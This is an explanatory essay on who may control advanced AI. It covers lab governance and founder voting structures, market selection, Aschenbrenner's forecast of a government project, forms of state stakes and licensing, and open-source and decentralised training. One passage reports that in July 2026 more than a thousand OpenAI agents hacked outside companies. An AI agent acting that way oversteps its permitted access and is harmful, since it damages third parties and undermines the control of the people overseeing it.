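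Selection could overpower founders' intentions only under several conditions, one of which is that acting on those intentions is expensive. Anthropic maintains in its prospectus that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If businesses pay more for a reliable model, a company that takes care to make its model reliable gains a competitive advantage. It would still be at a disadvantage if it took costly precautions that no customer notices.

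The pressure would also need time to work. Imagine two labs with equal budgets. One doubles its budget every year, while the other has scruples that hold its growth to 1.8 times a year. After four years, the scrupulous lab's budget relative to its rival's is:

(1.8 ÷ 2)⁴ ≈ 0.66

That is a serious handicap, but hardly enough to eliminate a lab. Even small scruples could push a lab out of the race if superintelligence were decades away, but if it were four years away, a lab with two thirds of the leader's budget might still build it first.

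Finally, founders would have to lack protection from the market, and governments would have to leave the market alone. Pueyo doubts that reform would be easy once economies depend on automated firms. The arguments from selection and scale conflict over whether founders are protected. The harder it is for newcomers to enter, the fewer rivals an established company has, and the freer it is to do what its founders want. Google and Meta can also pay for AI out of advertising revenue, whereas a lab that relies on outside money has to persuade investors again before each larger model.

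The need for capital changed OpenAI's structure within a few years. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 so that it would not need to make a financial return, but four years later they created a profit-making arm to raise money for compute and staff. This doesn't show that the need for capital will determine the goals of OpenAI's models. Selection seems likely to influence how fast labs move and what they sell well before it determines the goals of their systems.

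### Would a few accountable developers be safer?

Companies at the frontier answer the charge that they hold too much power by arguing that somebody is going to build superintelligence, so it should be a small number of careful developers whom others can hold to account. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has long voiced concern about AI falling into authoritarian or nefarious hands.

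Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose each developer has the same small chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* developers:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, three developers give a yearly risk of about 3%, and thirty give about 26%. Three companies are also easier for a government to inspect than thirty, and they can more easily agree to slow down.

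But the formula covers only accidents and treats *p* as fixed. Three companies in a close race might each take more risks than thirty under less pressure. Having few developers also makes deliberate abuse more dangerous, because fewer rivals have the means to resist a company that turns its system against everyone else. This was Zuckerberg's main reason for spreading superintelligence widely. The case for having few developers therefore depends heavily on their being "accountable".

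O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, rejects the defence altogether in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence is itself a way of gaining power. Executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology present themselves as indispensable guardians, which helps them justify huge investments, light regulation and decisions by a small group. This talk also distracts from present harms, such as software that monitors warehouse workers' every movement.

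A company that profits from being thought indispensable is a poor judge of whether it is, but its warning can be self-serving and still true. Philosophers and scientists with nothing to sell have given the same warning. O'Sullivan's own examples also count against the claim about light regulation, and suggest that if the warnings were meant to avoid oversight, they partly backfired. He notes that a US executive order, since revoked, placed its strongest duties on the developers of the largest models, and that Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme risks.

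### Who controls the labs

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its seven co-founders own a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Holders of ordinary shares, including the founders and members of the public, have the other 49.9%. Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four of the seven can direct its vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

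But the founders don't choose most of the board. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, says that it brings together experts in AI and ethics. Anthropic intends it to have five independent trustees, who have no power over daily operations. KSL reports that the founders' special share will disappear once most of them have left. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

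This protects Anthropic from the market, which is one of the things that would weaken selection for profit. Anthropic warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. But Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the prospectus came out, that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. If they keep that power after the listing, the trust will last only as long as shareholders tolerate it. Protection from shareholders also doesn't make Anthropic accountable to the public, who elect neither the founders nor the trustees.

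OpenAI also has a mission-focused non-profit in control of a company that must weigh public benefit against profit. It accepted conditions on this structure in an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general. One critic told Fortune he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to change the agreement if it got in the way of a stock market listing.

Control is simpler at Meta and SpaceX. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, Zuckerberg has shares with extra votes. SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk's hands. Zuckerberg can replace the directors who review Meta's new models, but Anthropic's founders cannot remove the directors the trust elects, so Anthropic's board is the stronger check on paper.

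A few large companies can influence the labs even without votes, because the labs depend on them for both money and computers. Google owns its lab outright, and Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Google and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, which gives its strategic partners minimal voting rights. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which in turn promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

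In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman over concerns about his candour. Microsoft had no formal control over the board, but it offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave en masse, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had fired him left. O'Sullivan concludes that Microsoft's leverage decided the matter. The employees mattered more than he allows, since Microsoft's offer would have meant little if they had stayed put. Either way, the board had full legal authority but lost to people who controlled the money, the computing and the skills.

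### Do companies only pass on their customers' demand?

Defenders of the consumer view can accept all of this and still deny that companies are in charge. Anthropic's customers mostly pay by usage, so a model that nobody wanted would earn almost nothing. On this view, executives and trustees can only build what customers will pay for.

Those customers are often other companies. Five of them supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A bank that buys an AI system to handle complaints wants to settle them cheaply, while the person complaining wants a refund. Both are users in some sense, but only the bank pays Anthropic. So even if AI companies did nothing but respond to demand, they would mostly be responding to businesses.

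Companies also have a wide choice of what to build, because many different products would sell. Anthropic kept safeguards on Fable 5 that many of its users found too broad, which it probably would not have done if it only followed their wishes. Customers can leave over such decisions, and a lab that lost enough of them could not afford its next model. That gives customers a veto, but they can use it only after the company has chosen what to train and how the model should behave.

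Customers' veto also depends on the lab needing their money. Investors already cover much of the cost of frontier models, and they might cover all of it for a lab that seemed close to superintelligence. If a system could make valuable discoveries by itself, its owner might not need customers for its services, because the owner could profit directly from the discoveries.

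## The view that states will take the lead

A company that no longer needed customers would still have to obey some government. People who expect states to take the lead also argue that a technology that can decide wars ends up under state direction, whoever developed it or paid for it. A government can leave phones and search engines to the market, but a company whose machines could defeat an army could also defeat the government. American companies, for example, make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one.

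### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on aligning superhuman systems, gave the best-known version of this view in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay of June 2024. He begins with strategic advantage in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He thinks superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, who could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the US-led coalition in troops and tanks, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. In a ground war of 100 hours, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

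Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be just as decisive. Simple arithmetic shows what that requires:

technological lead = lead in time × speed-up of research

If a century of progress took a decade, progress would be ten times faster, and a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, a gap like the one in the Gulf War. If the need to build and test weapons limited the speed-up to threefold, the same lead would equal only six to nine years. That would be a serious advantage, but hardly enough to make an opponent's nuclear weapons useless, as he thinks superintelligence might.

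The next step in the argument is that models can be stolen. A finished model is a file, and a spy who copies it gets the result of all the money spent on it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner adds that a lab's unpublished methods could be worth as much to China as a tenfold increase in computing. He considered Google DeepMind's security perhaps the best of any lab's, yet the company placed itself at level 0 on a scale where only level 4 offers a chance against the most capable states. A security expert told him that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal a model if that were its top priority. Only something like a government project would bring the chance of theft below 10%, because governments can vet staff, imprison people who leak secrets and put soldiers around data centres.

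Labs also have little incentive to tighten security themselves. If strict security slows a lab's research by 10%, the lab falls behind its rivals, even though the country gains if every lab accepts the delay. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that companies are far from having security that could withstand attacks by states, and that reaching it would slow research a lot.

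Aschenbrenner concludes from these premises, in *The Project*, that the United States will have some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily. The arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the state; he doesn't expect the government to employ everyone directly. Civilian uses would follow once the danger had passed, as Boeing's work on bombers led to the 707 airliner, so ordinary users would get superintelligence after the government and without its military uses.

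He calls this a prediction rather than a recommendation, but he mostly argues that the government should step in, and governments often don't do what they should. His best evidence that the American government would step in is its response to Covid. In early March 2020 officials were still playing down the danger, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of national income.

His security argument also does not establish his conclusion. A government can impose strict security on private contractors, and people from the labs and national security are already drafting a standard in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A takeover would not make the machines secure either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing parts could bring Chinese sabotage into its own data centres.

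Aschenbrenner's other main reason is the chain of command. He doesn't want a chief executive to control the most powerful weapon in the world, and he trusts the checks that have restrained the American state for two centuries, including courts and generals who refuse illegal orders. OpenAI's special governance collapsed when it was first tested, in November 2023. But superintelligence could remove some of the checks on the state. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with an obedient robot army would no longer need to fear a coup. An elected president with such an army would likewise not need generals who might refuse illegal orders. He concedes that hardly anyone has worked out what the checks on a government project would be, and suggests that the Senate should at least confirm its key officials.

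### How the forecast stands in late 2026

Aschenbrenner has been much better at predicting technology than politics. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked the forecasts against events up to May 2026. Aschenbrenner had correctly expected that models would improve by thinking for longer and that electricity would be the main limit on American data centres. He had also expected the labs to merge, Congress to appropriate trillions and a coalition of democracies to form, but none of this had happened. He had asked rhetorically whether anyone would have run the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, but Washington has since approved the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies there and in Saudi Arabia.

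The government has used some of the language he predicted. The executive order of November 2025 invoked the Manhattan Project in creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI at national laboratories. But the order left the frontier labs private.

He also expected an alarming demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems, to make the state intervene. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). The hack helped bring about a voluntary accord between the White House and the labs rather than a takeover. On 4 October, President Donald Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under four officials, including the director of national intelligence. The force will coordinate the government's dealings with companies, consumers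 and other groups, and has no stated role in building anything, according to his announcement, printed in full in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). Days earlier, Trump had ruled out nationalising the labs, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and because he predicts a sudden change, a quiet period beforehand is only weak evidence against him. Still, a merged lab with trillions in public money by the end of 2028 now looks unlikely. A weaker forecast, that security officials would gain more say over private labs, looks much more plausible. His claim that the government would step in if a lab built superintelligence remains untested.

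### What each form of state leadership gives the state

A state can lead in at least six ways, and they confer different powers:

| Form | Paying | Allocating compute | Specifying behaviour | Permitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its own systems |
| Public-private project | In part | Jointly | Jointly | Over who takes part |
| Equity stake | When it buys the shares | Only with enough votes or board seats | Only with enough votes or board seats | Only with a special veto |
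| Purchasing | For what it uses | Over what it buys | In the versions it buys | No |
| Subsidy | In part | If the terms say so | If the terms say so | No |
| Licensing | No | No | Through conditions | Yes |

The rights attached to a government's shares matter more than the number of shares. The US government holds stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but got no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, its "golden share" lets it veto some of the company's decisions.

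Similar proposals for AI labs range from a small government stake to near control. OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5% in July 2026, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake. When Time asked Trump about taking shares in both companies, he said "I might", Stan reports. Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary report in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies* that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the top AI companies give 50% of their stock to a public fund. His plan includes representation on their boards, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Blindsides CEO Buddies With Plan for Wild Power Grab*.

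Supporters often present a small stake as a way for citizens to share in the wealth from AI. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI is seeking, and with about 340 million Americans:

value per person = 5% × $1.4 trillion ÷ 340 million ≈ $206

If the fund earned and paid out 4% a year, each person would get about $8 a year. Sanders's 50% would pay ten times as much. The board seats would probably matter more than the money.

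Purchasing gives a government influence in proportion to its share of the market. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was for $200 million, while OpenAI alone committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026. AI developers have also committed $2.4 billion of compute to the Genesis Mission, Townhall reports, which gives the state some computing to allocate without paying for it.

Licensing costs a government the least and can be the most drastic option. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and creating a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Until a review process existed, the bill would also restrict any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls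 for AI Superintelligence Ban*. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about twice that many. The bill is still in committee, and although Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trump opposes regulating AI. If it passed, the state would decide the future of superintelligence by preventing it, leaving none for anyone to direct.

### A partnership between allies

A public-private project is the hardest form to picture because the partners have to divide every power between them. Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, offers a detailed design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield expects that by 2030 a single training run could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's and draw five gigawatts. Only the richest companies and states could afford it. The choice would then be among a project run by a technology giant, one run by a single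 nation, and one the United States shares with allies and companies. Belfield prefers the shared project, considering it more legitimate and less threatening to other countries.

The plan begins with licensing. A developer would notify its government before a large training run, and later submit evidence that the run was acceptably safe. The developer would also protect the model against theft, report how it used its chips, and let outsiders test the model before release. To catch secret training, an auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared run. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would check each country's system, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips.

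The partnership would start with a pilot project and, if that worked, grow to absorb the remaining frontier projects. The allies would seek agreements with their adversaries only after that. The partners would train frontier models together at a few heavily guarded sites. Governments would use the supply of chips to control permission, and would share the other three powers with the companies.

Belfield counts access to chips as a key incentive to join. It would attract countries that cannot get enough chips, but Amazon and Google already can, so it would attract them only if governments first threatened to cut them off. The design also depends on frontier training staying expensive and concentrated, and Belfield accepts that it would lose much of its purpose if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, changed that. The more immediate obstacle is political, because the plan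 needs the United States to want to share, and Dubach finds that Washington has lately treated its partners more as sources of leverage than as allies.

### Other states and "sovereign AI"

Governments outside the United States mostly want to avoid depending on American companies for something as basic as computing. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) surveys their methods. China treats AI infrastructure as an industrial and geopolitical project. The Gulf states invest through sovereign wealth funds, which manage a country's savings. The European Union is raising capital for public computing centres that it calls AI factories and gigafactories. India gives domestic developers public funding and access to compute, and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return.

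These states also want a say in what models tell people. GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, contrary to the South Korean government's position, and this spurred efforts to build Korean models. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) recount this case in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* and criticise what governments get for their money. Companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models, so a country seeking independence may end up paying the same suppliers.

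Yew and colleagues compare this with the concessions that let British and American companies control oil production in the Middle East in the 20th century. They acknowledge a difference, which seems to leave AI buyers in a worse position. Oil states could eventually nationalise the industry because the oil was under their own soil. A government that seized a data centre full of Nvidia chips would have no claim on the next generation of chips. The Gulf funds have the money, but they needed Washington's approval to buy the chips. In terms of the four powers, they can pay and allocate, but another state holds the power to permit.

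China is the main exception, because it makes its own chips. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Huawei's AI chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total.

Smaller states still gain something from having their own chips. An open-weight model running on them would keep working through a shutdown like that of Fable 5, though it would not keep these states from falling behind. An article published by the OECD argues that public computing should aim to reduce dependence and create public value rather than compete with commercial systems.

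### Should states take the lead?

The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May 2026 for nationalising parts of the AI industry. They gave three main reasons, according to The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*. The first is that advanced AI could help someone crash a power grid or design a lethal pathogen, so it deserves the same treatment as nuclear technology. The second is that a handful of firms could turn their economic power into political power. The third is that public research and everybody's data helped create the models, so the public deserves a share of the proceeds.

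Khanna, who summarised their case, replies that states cannot contain code as they can uranium, because it has already spread to millions of laptops. He fears that state-owned labs would be slower and less capable, and would prefer governments to act as referees. His point about code is right for existing models, but building a new frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, and Belfield notes that fewer companies make those than make many nuclear goods. The nuclear analogy therefore works better for controlling who builds new models than for recalling existing ones. It supports licensing at least as much as state ownership, because governments also control civilian reactors they do not own.

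The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to seize the AI companies without paying for them. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls this a question of sovereignty in which the people must prevail over a few oligarchs. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. But that would put the companies under the president, and Ackerman also objects to how deeply they are embedding themselves in the security state. Seizure would make them fully part of it unless Congress or the courts kept control of the seized companies.

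*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security, makes the more limited case that if investors gave up on the two labs, the public could take them over, hold pay to civil service levels and return them to their stated mission. This would avoid a fight with wealthy owners, but taxpayers would be buying the labs just when investors had decided they were bad businesses.

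Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. He argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that government co-ownership would leave officials to choose the firms and designs. DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model supports his argument, since it came from outside the leading group of labs. The argument is much weaker against a small non-voting stake, which wouldn't require officials to choose any designs. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general rules, which could also address Baig and Annett's concern about fairness.

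Some of the people who might lose their companies have been open to the idea. Altman said in early 2026 that he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, Futurism reports, although he considered it unlikely on the current course. Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells software to governments, claims that OpenAI and Anthropic talk about government involvement to shed legal liabilities and secure their finances, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). Even if he is right about their motives, a government project could still be safer, but his suspicion is a good reason to look closely at the terms.

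Kalash thinks nationalisation has already begun, through equity stakes, subsidies, public contracts, export controls and national security vetoes. This is a very broad use of the word, since governments subsidise farms and regulate airlines without anyone saying they have nationalised them. Kalash's own proposal would also stop well short of state control. An independent fund would hold the government's shares, which would carry few or no votes, and officials would have no special power over models' outputs.

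Kalash's more important warning is that a state with shares in an AI company may become reluctant to investigate it or break it up. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute made the same complaint to CBS News about the stakes the government already holds, comparing it to a referee with a financial interest in the teams. A 5% non-voting stake would give the government almost no control over OpenAI but a reason to want the company's profits to grow.

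## The view that open communities matter most

Companies and governments compete over frontier computing, but they run most of it on software that none of them owns. Linux, an operating system that thousands of programmers maintain together and anyone may copy, runs machines in both commercial data centres and government laboratories. People who think open communities matter most consider this typical. They argue that people who share code and models produce the decisive advances, and that sharing stops any company or state from keeping those advances to itself. They also expect users to help build the technology, unlike Zuckerberg, who supports open models but describes users mostly as instructing products that a company has built.

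### Why sharing works for software

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond (1997) compared two ways of writing software. In the "cathedral", which he associated with most commercial software, a small team works in private until a version is ready. In the "bazaar", developers publish early and often and let anyone suggest corrections. Raymond had seen the bazaar approach work for Linux and tested it on his own email program, fetchmail. According to university notes on the essay, also called *The Cathedral and The Bazaar*, new versions of Linux came out every few weeks on average, and sometimes within hours, while other projects typically took months.

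Raymond's best-known claim is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that with enough testers, somebody will run into almost any fault and somebody will find the fix obvious. Suppose each tester has a small chance *q* of finding a particular fault. With *n* testers:

chance that someone finds it = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each tester has a 0.1% chance of finding a fault, ten testers have a 1% chance of finding it between them, a thousand have a 63% chance, and five thousand are almost certain to find it. A company would have to hire five thousand testers, but the users of an open program test it by using it. These odds depend on people actually looking for faults, which they don't always do. A serious flaw in OpenSSL, an open program that much of the web relied on for encryption, went unnoticed for two years until 2014.

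Eric von Hippel's *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) explained why users would write software themselves. A manufacturer has to guess what its customers want, and often guesses badly. Users, whether firms or individuals, can make exactly what they need and borrow the rest from others who share. Von Hippel expected communities that share in this way to form when some people know things that others don't, are willing to reveal them for free, and have an audience that can use them.

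Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Both cases support von Hippel's point about unmet needs, but they are weaker evidence that users make the decisive advances, since none of these models is near the frontier.

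### Linux and PyTorch

Linux is much better evidence. According to Command Linux, it ran one of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers in 1998, all of them by November 2017, and still all of them in November 2024. Supercomputers need customised operating systems. The Linux news site It's FOSS points out that customising Unix, Linux's proprietary rival, was expensive, whereas engineers could change Linux themselves and paid no licence fee. Openness can't be the whole explanation, because FreeBSD was also free and open but never caught on for supercomputers. Linux probably benefited from having more contributors, each of whom made it more useful to the next.

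PyTorch plays a similar part in AI. It is a free library of code that handles much of the mathematics of training, and most AI researchers use it. Meta's researchers developed it, and in 2022 the company handed it to an independent foundation. Sharing has prevented a monopoly in this layer of computing, because Meta's competitors can use PyTorch to train rival models, and Meta cannot charge them for it or cut them off.

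But writing the software gives programmers little say over the machines. LineShine, the most powerful supercomputer on the current TOP500 list (2026), is at a national centre in Shenzhen and runs Kylin, a Chinese version of Linux. El Capitan, which it displaced from first place, also runs Linux, and the US government uses it for work on nuclear weapons. Linux programmers cannot forbid its use on either machine, because open-source licences allow any purpose. Free software may even strengthen the largest owners of computers, because if every lab has the same good tools, the number of chips matters more.

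### How far open models lag behind

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that scores old and new models on one scale to find when a closed model had first matched each open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

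When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day each day because no better open model came out. Lags measured at launch therefore make open models look more competitive than they are for most of the year. The gap also shows no clear sign of closing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its launch in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. The average lag in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

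The lag tends to be longer on more specialised tests. Epoch AI found that the best open model was six to seven months behind at hacking, and that open models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten. CAISI, its American counterpart, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall in April 2026. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional knowledge work, which means winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

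Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are generally more robust than open ones with similar scores, because benchmarks miss some of what makes a model useful. So three months is probably near the low end of the true range. All these comparisons also leave out the labs' unreleased models.

### Who makes the open models

Companies make nearly all the leading open models. The main Chinese companies are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Amazon, Nvidia and the startup Reflection have released open models in the United States, as has Mistral in France. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

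These companies also decide model by model how open to be. Epoch AI lists many of Alibaba's Qwen models as open, but not Qwen3-Max, which is larger and available only through a service. Meta released its flagship openly in 2024, withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026, and openly released the much smaller Muse Glimmer in August. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 eleven days before the date it had set for publishing the weights, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

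Mozilla examined 16 notable "open" releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. This weakens Raymond's argument as applied to models. Thousands of testers can notice a bad answer, but they cannot trace it to data they have never seen. They can retrain their own copies, but Moonshot's next model will include their improvements only if Moonshot chooses to add them.

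Models also don't divide up as neatly as software. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who argued that volunteers can outperform firms when work splits into modules, the pieces come in many sizes, and combining them takes little effort. Someone can write a Linux driver for one printer without understanding the rest of the system, but training adjusts a model's parameters together, so nobody can write a few thousand of them separately.

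For most models, then, "open" describes how a company released them and says little about who drove the work. There are exceptions. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and code. In September 2026 the nonprofit behind Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) began the largest run yet in its Marin project, with the code, experiments and training logs open to the public. A common rule of thumb gives the compute it needs, where tokens are the word fragments a model learns from and active parameters are those it uses for each token:

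training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is more than half the compute Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2, a leading open model of late 2025, so an open project can come close to the scale of a serious company. But Marin received this compute as a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, not from its community.

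### Pooling computers over the internet

A community without a rich donor could pool its own machines. Folding@home did this for medical research by sending volunteers' computers small pieces of a simulation of how proteins move. In 2020, when many people joined to help with Covid research, it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

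Slow home connections barely mattered, because each computer could work alone for a long time and then send back a small result. Training a model normally requires constant contact:

1. Each machine holds a copy of the model and works through its own batch of examples.
2. It calculates how every parameter should change.
3. The machines exchange these changes and average them.
4. They all update their copies and start the next batch.

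The exchange is the problem. Connections over the internet are about 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre, according to Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms*. Epoch AI worked out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, if each number took 32 bits and each home could upload 60 million bits a second:

time per exchange = 2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

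The factor of two covers sending and receiving. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 exchanges, so volunteers would need roughly 5,000 years.

Researchers have found several ways to send less data. With Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, each machine takes up to 500 training steps alone before it syncs with the others. That would cut 5,000 years to ten. Using 4 bits for each number instead of 32 would cut it to 15 months, and sending only the most important quarter of the changes would cut it to about four months. These savings may not combine so neatly in practice, and the methods make training less efficient. With DiLoCo, going from one machine or cluster to eight wastes about a third of the compute. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 machines or clusters would need six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result.

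Pluralis divides the model among the machines, so that home computers with little memory can take part. Prime Intellect, another startup, found a task better suited to volunteers because most machines could work without waiting for one another, as with Folding@home. In its *INTELLECT-2*, anyone could contribute hardware to help train a model with 32 billion parameters to reason. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, and others used the scored attempts to adjust the model.

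### How the results compare with the frontier

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a useful point of comparison. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, making it one of the largest training runs of 2025.

| Project | Type | Compute (operations) | How many times larger Grok 4's training was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home | Hypothetical: 100 days at its 2020 peak | 2 × 10²⁵ | 25 |
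| Marin | Donated chips, 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 |
| Covenant-72B | Training over the internet, 2026 | 5 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Training over the internet, 2024 | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |

At its peak, Folding@home showed how much computing power volunteers can assemble for a cause they care about. The project never trained a language model, but a hundred days at its peak speed would have been about enough to train GPT-4.

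*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters whose contributors could join and leave the training freely. The model performed about as well as models of similar size that companies had trained in data centres. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports about 20 contributors, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and says the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a little old-fashioned now. Anyone could join in principle, but few households own eight of these expensive chips.

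A newer project, Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, has extended distributed training to about 100 billion parameters. By the same rule of thumb, such a model would need to train on more than 800 trillion tokens to match Grok 4's compute, about 46 times as many as Marin planned to use. Prime Intellect returned to training in a data centre for INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025. The company used 512 Nvidia chips in one cluster, when OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million, and started from a model that Z.ai had already trained, according to Prime Intellect (2025).

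Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier training. At those rates, decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030, because the projects would need someone to supply the chips. The world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Many of them must sit idle at times, but their owners have little reason to lend them.

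Better methods will help hyperscalers as well as volunteers, because hyperscalers can use them to join several data centres into one training run (*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025). If both groups get the same improvement, the group with more chips still trains the larger model.

### Could compute be a commons?

People can share software freely because copying it takes nothing from anyone, but when one person uses an hour of compute on a chip, nobody else can use it. Garrido-Merchán builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for showing that farmers and fishers had often managed shared water and fish stocks well for centuries. Economists had once expected people to ruin any shared resource of this kind. The successful groups had clear membership and rules about who contributed and who took what. Members could change the rules, and they punished cheating, mildly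 at first.

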